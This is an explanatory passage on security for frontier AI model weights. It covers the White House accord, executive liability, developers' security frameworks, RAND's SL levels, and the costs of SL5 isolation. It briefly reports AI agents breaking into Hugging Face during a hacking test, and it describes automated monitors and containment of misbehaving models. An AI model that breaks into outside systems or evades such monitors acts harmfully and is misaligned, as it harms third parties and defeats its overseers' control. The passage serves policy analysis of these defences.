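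### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments in four layers:

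1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord mainly covers what models might do to others. It doesn't mention doors, guards or stolen drives, so a company could keep every promise in it and still store weights in a badly protected data hall. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to AI developers, haven't signed it.

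Still, the structure would suit physical security well, because a committee that already hears from an outside auditor could ask the same auditor to test a data centre. The auditor's independence would be a concern, since the company hires the auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The dates make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, but the government can't fine that company. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

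### Should executives be personally liable?

Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the company. Supporters of personal liability argue that these penalties are too weak because shareholders pay the fine, often after the executive who refused to pay for better security has left. An executive who could lose money or be banned from management would have a stronger reason to read an exception before signing it.

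Since 2002 the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. An AI developer's chief executive could similarly certify that each site holding model weights has a named person in charge and that its defences have been tested recently.

The main objection is that companies might use the security chief as a scapegoat, even when the weak point was a door the landlord controlled. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had spent two years as a defendant. Good candidates may avoid a job with that risk, or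 accept it only if the company promises to cover their costs, which weakens the incentive.

Liability can also encourage concealment. Suppose reporting a theft would cost an executive $100,000, while hiding it would cost $300,000 if discovered, with a one in five chance of discovery. Hiding it would cost $60,000 on average, so a selfish executive would keep quiet. Lawmakers can change this by punishing cover-ups much more heavily, or by not punishing executives who took reasonable care and reported promptly.

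Joe Sullivan's case shows that a chief security officer can be convicted of covering up a breach without being charged with failing to prevent it. Sullivan held that job at Uber in 2016, when hackers copied data about 57 million users and drivers. Federal officials were already investigating Uber's security when the company paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to stay silent. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime, and he received probation.

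Companies may also stay silent about a breach without breaking any law. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wants companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses. Personal liability could discourage this if executives feared every near miss they reported would become evidence against them.

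The best compromise is probably to hold executives liable for knowingly false statements, concealment, and accepting a serious risk without good reason, but not for every successful attack. In the drive case, the liability should fall on the executive who accepted unencrypted copies in the servers and the one who approved overnight storage in a van. The guard and the technician followed instructions, but they are the two people on camera, so they would be the easiest to blame if there were no written record of the executives' decisions.

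## How much physical security is enough

An executive can be accountable for a site's security only if there is a standard to meet. Current laws don't specify how long a door must withstand an attack or how quickly guards must arrive, so developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to plan for. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework (a document on how they plan to manage risks as their models improve) in 2025. Most such initiatives are voluntary. The published commitments don't go as far as SL5, and specialists disagree about whether developers should prepare for it.

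### What developers have promised

The table compares Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of the version it describes.

| Developer and version | Attackers it plans for | Physical security |
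|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state | One of several measures around sensitive systems |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "External and internal adversaries", with no stated level of ability | One layer of defence among several |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on what the model can do, from roughly SL2 to SL4 | Follows from RAND's levels |
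| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves, with no stated level of ability | No separate standard |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated attackers who don't work for a state | No separate standard |

None of the five explicitly claims to resist a top-priority operation by a leading state. Google DeepMind comes closest, recommending about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force wants SL5, one level higher, for much the same kind of model, which is the case that matters most to both.

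OpenAI's promise is the hardest to test because the word "adversaries" covers both a disgruntled cleaner and a foreign intelligence service. Its framework does set requirements for more dangerous models. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must be protected by a listed set of security controls, including regular checks by outside auditors. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified controls good enough for that level.

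The framework's controls follow general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which don't test whether guards would arrive in time. OpenAI has also let outside researchers work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will assess how its models behave and how well the company monitors them. These organisations specialise in AI models, and testing physical security takes different skills. No outside test of the guards or barriers at a site that holds frontier weights appears to be public, for OpenAI or anyone else.

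### OpenAI's new requirements in 2026

OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after two events. In July, its AI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Then a new model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

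OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised better encryption and protection for weights, and announced a pause on any Astra work that didn't yet meet the new rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail 11 days later. OpenAI now isolates code that its models write, cuts riskier work off from the internet and uses automated monitors to watch the models. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

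Neither August announcement mentions guards, doors or buildings, understandably, since the attacker in July was software already running on OpenAI's machines. The same isolation should also make theft harder for a remote hacker, but it won't slow down someone who walks out with a drive. OpenAI may have better physical security than it describes in public, since publishing details about guards would help intruders.

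### Estimates of current levels

Few outsiders have estimated which of RAND's levels developers have reached. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she talks to the companies' security staff, but she also has a reason to stress how far they have to go. Her estimate was 19 months old by December 2026.

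IAPS also judges that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues more narrowly about Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by large technology companies, whose staff can reach the machines, and the post argues that it probably couldn't stop a spying team inside one of those companies. The promise covers a cloud provider's technician if he counts as an outsider working for a competitor, but not if he counts as a sophisticated insider.

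### The argument for SL5

The case that Thiergart and the Task Force make for SL5 runs roughly as follows:

1. The most capable AI models, and the methods behind them, will have great strategic value.
2. Leading states will therefore mount top-priority operations to steal or sabotage them.
3. Stopping such operations takes special buildings, special chips and vetted staff, which take years to prepare.
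4. Nobody can tell years in advance exactly when a developer will need these defences.
5. So developers should start preparing before they are sure of the need.

A developer that accepts this argument has to spend money on defences it may never use, but it doesn't have to run every data centre at SL5 today.

### What a theft would gain

Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. By that measure, a state that steals a closed model saves itself about four months of waiting for an open-weight equivalent. OpenAI likewise predicted, in an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, that the most advanced hacking abilities won't stay with a few American companies for long.

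A competitor can also imitate a model by distillation, which needs only the model's answers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more misuse, including by groups that want to distill its models. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting one coordinated campaign. The better distillation works, the less a thief gains by breaking into a building. However, the developer can detect and close suspicious accounts, whereas it can't take back a stolen file.

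Supporters of SL5 have two good replies. The first is that four months can be a long time. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. A thief with that model could have used such flaws before anyone repaired them, even if a free model with the same skills came out the following spring.

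The other reply is that a four-month lead may soon be worth more. One of the Critical thresholds in OpenAI's framework is the point where AI does so much of the research that a new generation of model takes about four weeks instead of 20. A four-month lead would then be about four generations, rather than less than one. The speed-up may not happen, and the makers of open models might automate their research too. But if research does speed up this much, the value of the weights will rise quickly and with little warning.

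### Whether leading states would try

States clearly spy on technology companies. It is less clear that a state would use an OC5 operation to steal model weights, because it may be cheaper to distill the model, hire the engineers who built it or download one nearly as good.

Thiergart argues that even if China is catching up anyway, AI projects still need protection from sabotage. If two countries are level when AI begins to automate its own development, a delay of weeks might decide which leads from then on. Each would then have a reason to damage the other's project, even if it had nothing to gain by copying it. She adds that covert damage might go unnoticed for a long time while wasting the victim's resources, and that China isn't the only country with skilled hackers.

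This answer is more persuasive about motive than about defence, because SL5 could prevent covert sabotage, such as a corrupted training run, but not a missile strike. Thiergart also wants to use SL5 to contain misbehaving AI models. She thinks strong containment would gain time, but that nobody could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely.

### Ideas that leave without a file

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods it used to make them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. A thief can use a stolen insight to improve every later model, although it does not provide a working model straight away, as stolen weights do. The same researchers report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor whose methods were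 two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power for the same result.

The study drew on 20 experts, half of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. It lists 44 methods of attack, most of them taken from RAND's work on model weights. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The experts worried most about human sources. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than the attacker's skill.

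The study sets five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each of which adds to RAND's level for weights with the same number.

| Level | Examples of added physical measures | Examples of limits on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Very few |
| ISL2 | Safe disposal of hardware and documents | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Clear desks; windows that outsiders can't see through | No personal devices for AI research |
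| ISL4 | Soundproof rooms, radio shielding, biometric entry, searches on leaving | Remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | The highest tier of physical protection; living quarters on site | No remote work on protected methods; nobody works in two of the most secret areas |

The measures become so intrusive because limits on outgoing data can't stop researchers from taking ideas home every evening or revealing them in conversation. Participants said that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have given away something as important as the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

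This weakens the argument for SL5 less than it might seem to, because a thief who has learned a training method still needs accelerators, data and skilled engineers to use it. Some secrets also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find the same thing. So a developer could reasonably spend heavily to protect its weights and a small number of long-lasting methods, and accept that the rest will leak. But if it expects its methods to be worth more than any one model, a well-guarded data centre isn't enough when its office meeting rooms have only ordinary security.

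### What strict isolation costs

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how strict isolation affects research. Its new controls were digital measures that fall well short of SL5, but the company said they had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and still had many tasks paused in mid-August. It said monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

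Thiergart thinks the extreme separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that US security clearances take too long, and that the best engineers won't move to an isolated data centre in the desert. Separating information is especially awkward in AI because researchers often combine ideas from several fields. The Task Force therefore wants to adapt government methods instead of copying them.

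There are serious objections to SL5. Security that prevents theft can also limit outside scrutiny. If only 30 people may use the most powerful model, outside researchers can't study it, and few others will notice if an executive misuses it. A developer that needs government help with vetting may also become dependent on the government. Smaller developers may be unable to afford SL5 sites, which would leave the most advanced work to a few rich companies.

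A developer can address part of this by letting critics work inside the company. OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors includes a secure workspace on its premises, a procedure for settling disputes and rules on publication. Requiring two people to approve sensitive operations also makes it harder for one executive to act alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards. At ISL4, though, they also include closer surveillance of staff and reviews of what they publish, which could deter whistleblowers as well as spies. A company that adopts those measures should give staff a way to reach an outside regulator without going through the security department.

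Weak security also has political dangers, because a stolen model could end up with an unaccountable government and without the developer's safeguards. The better response to the worry about concentrated power is probably to decide who will oversee a project before isolating it.

### Where the experts disagree

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. Their views on higher levels ranged from thinking SL3 was already enough to thinking no security measures would be enough.

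SL5 is worth the extra money only if SL3 is not enough and stronger defences can work. Nevo thinks both are true, but nobody has measured how much difference the higher levels make. A defence that doesn't stop a spy may still help by making the operation slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others said that such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of working for an attacker, the chance that at least one does is about 3 per cent with 30 people and about 63 per cent with 1,000. RAND's solution is to have most researchers use the model through a restricted interface that can't export the weights, so that hundreds can work with it while only a few can copy it.

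The 2026 study on insights found that experts disagreed about physical measures in particular. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielding and special rooms were necessary or worth the money. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought these measures were essential for defending against states. The intelligence specialists may know of operations that have never become public. They may also be used to employers that worry less about cost.

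The two sides agreed about the higher security levels more than their conclusions suggest. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be very expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted that stopping a capable attacker would require it. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets are worth the disruption. More security research won't resolve that, because the answer depends on how valuable AI becomes.

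### Preparing now and deciding later

The claim about lead times is the best supported part of the argument for SL5. OpenAI could introduce new isolation rules within weeks because they were mostly changes to software and networks. A shielded building needs specialised construction and approval, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to take years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the slow parts ready early, leaving six months for activation.

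A sensible division would put land, walls, shielding, chip design and the vetting of future custodians in the first stage. The developer would wait until activation to take the most disruptive steps, such as cutting the network off from the outside and moving researchers into guarded rooms. If construction takes three years, a developer that has prepared is exposed for six months after it sees the need, rather than the full three years.

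Whether preparing for SL5 is worthwhile depends on the cost and on how likely the developer is to need it. For example, if preparation costs $300 million and being unprepared when the need arises would cost $4 billion, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of needing SL5 is above 7.5 per cent. A company that counts only its own losses will set this threshold too high, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Governments therefore have a reason to share the cost. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level with, for instance, cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

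Operators also risk preparing the wrong thing. The Task Force hasn't settled how much shielding racks need or whether training can run across several sites, and a hall designed in 2026 might not suit the chips of 2029. It makes sense to start with cheap measures that will be useful in any case, such as buying enough land, leaving room for mantraps and inspecting walls before closing them.

Six months may also be too slow. After only a few days of testing, OpenAI went from expecting a strong model to being unable to rule out a Critical one, and by then the weights already existed. If research sped up to one generation every four weeks, a developer would produce about six more during a six-month activation. The trigger should therefore be an early warning, such as the first clear sign that AI is speeding up a developer's own research. Each developer should choose its trigger in advance, because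 none will want to be the first to slow its researchers down while competitors carry on.

Even an early trigger won't help if spies act before it. They could copy the weights while security is still ordinary, or plant an employee who later becomes a custodian. A developer that wants to keep the option of SL5 therefore has to protect the construction site and vet future custodians to SL5 standards from the start, even while the rest of the company works at SL3.
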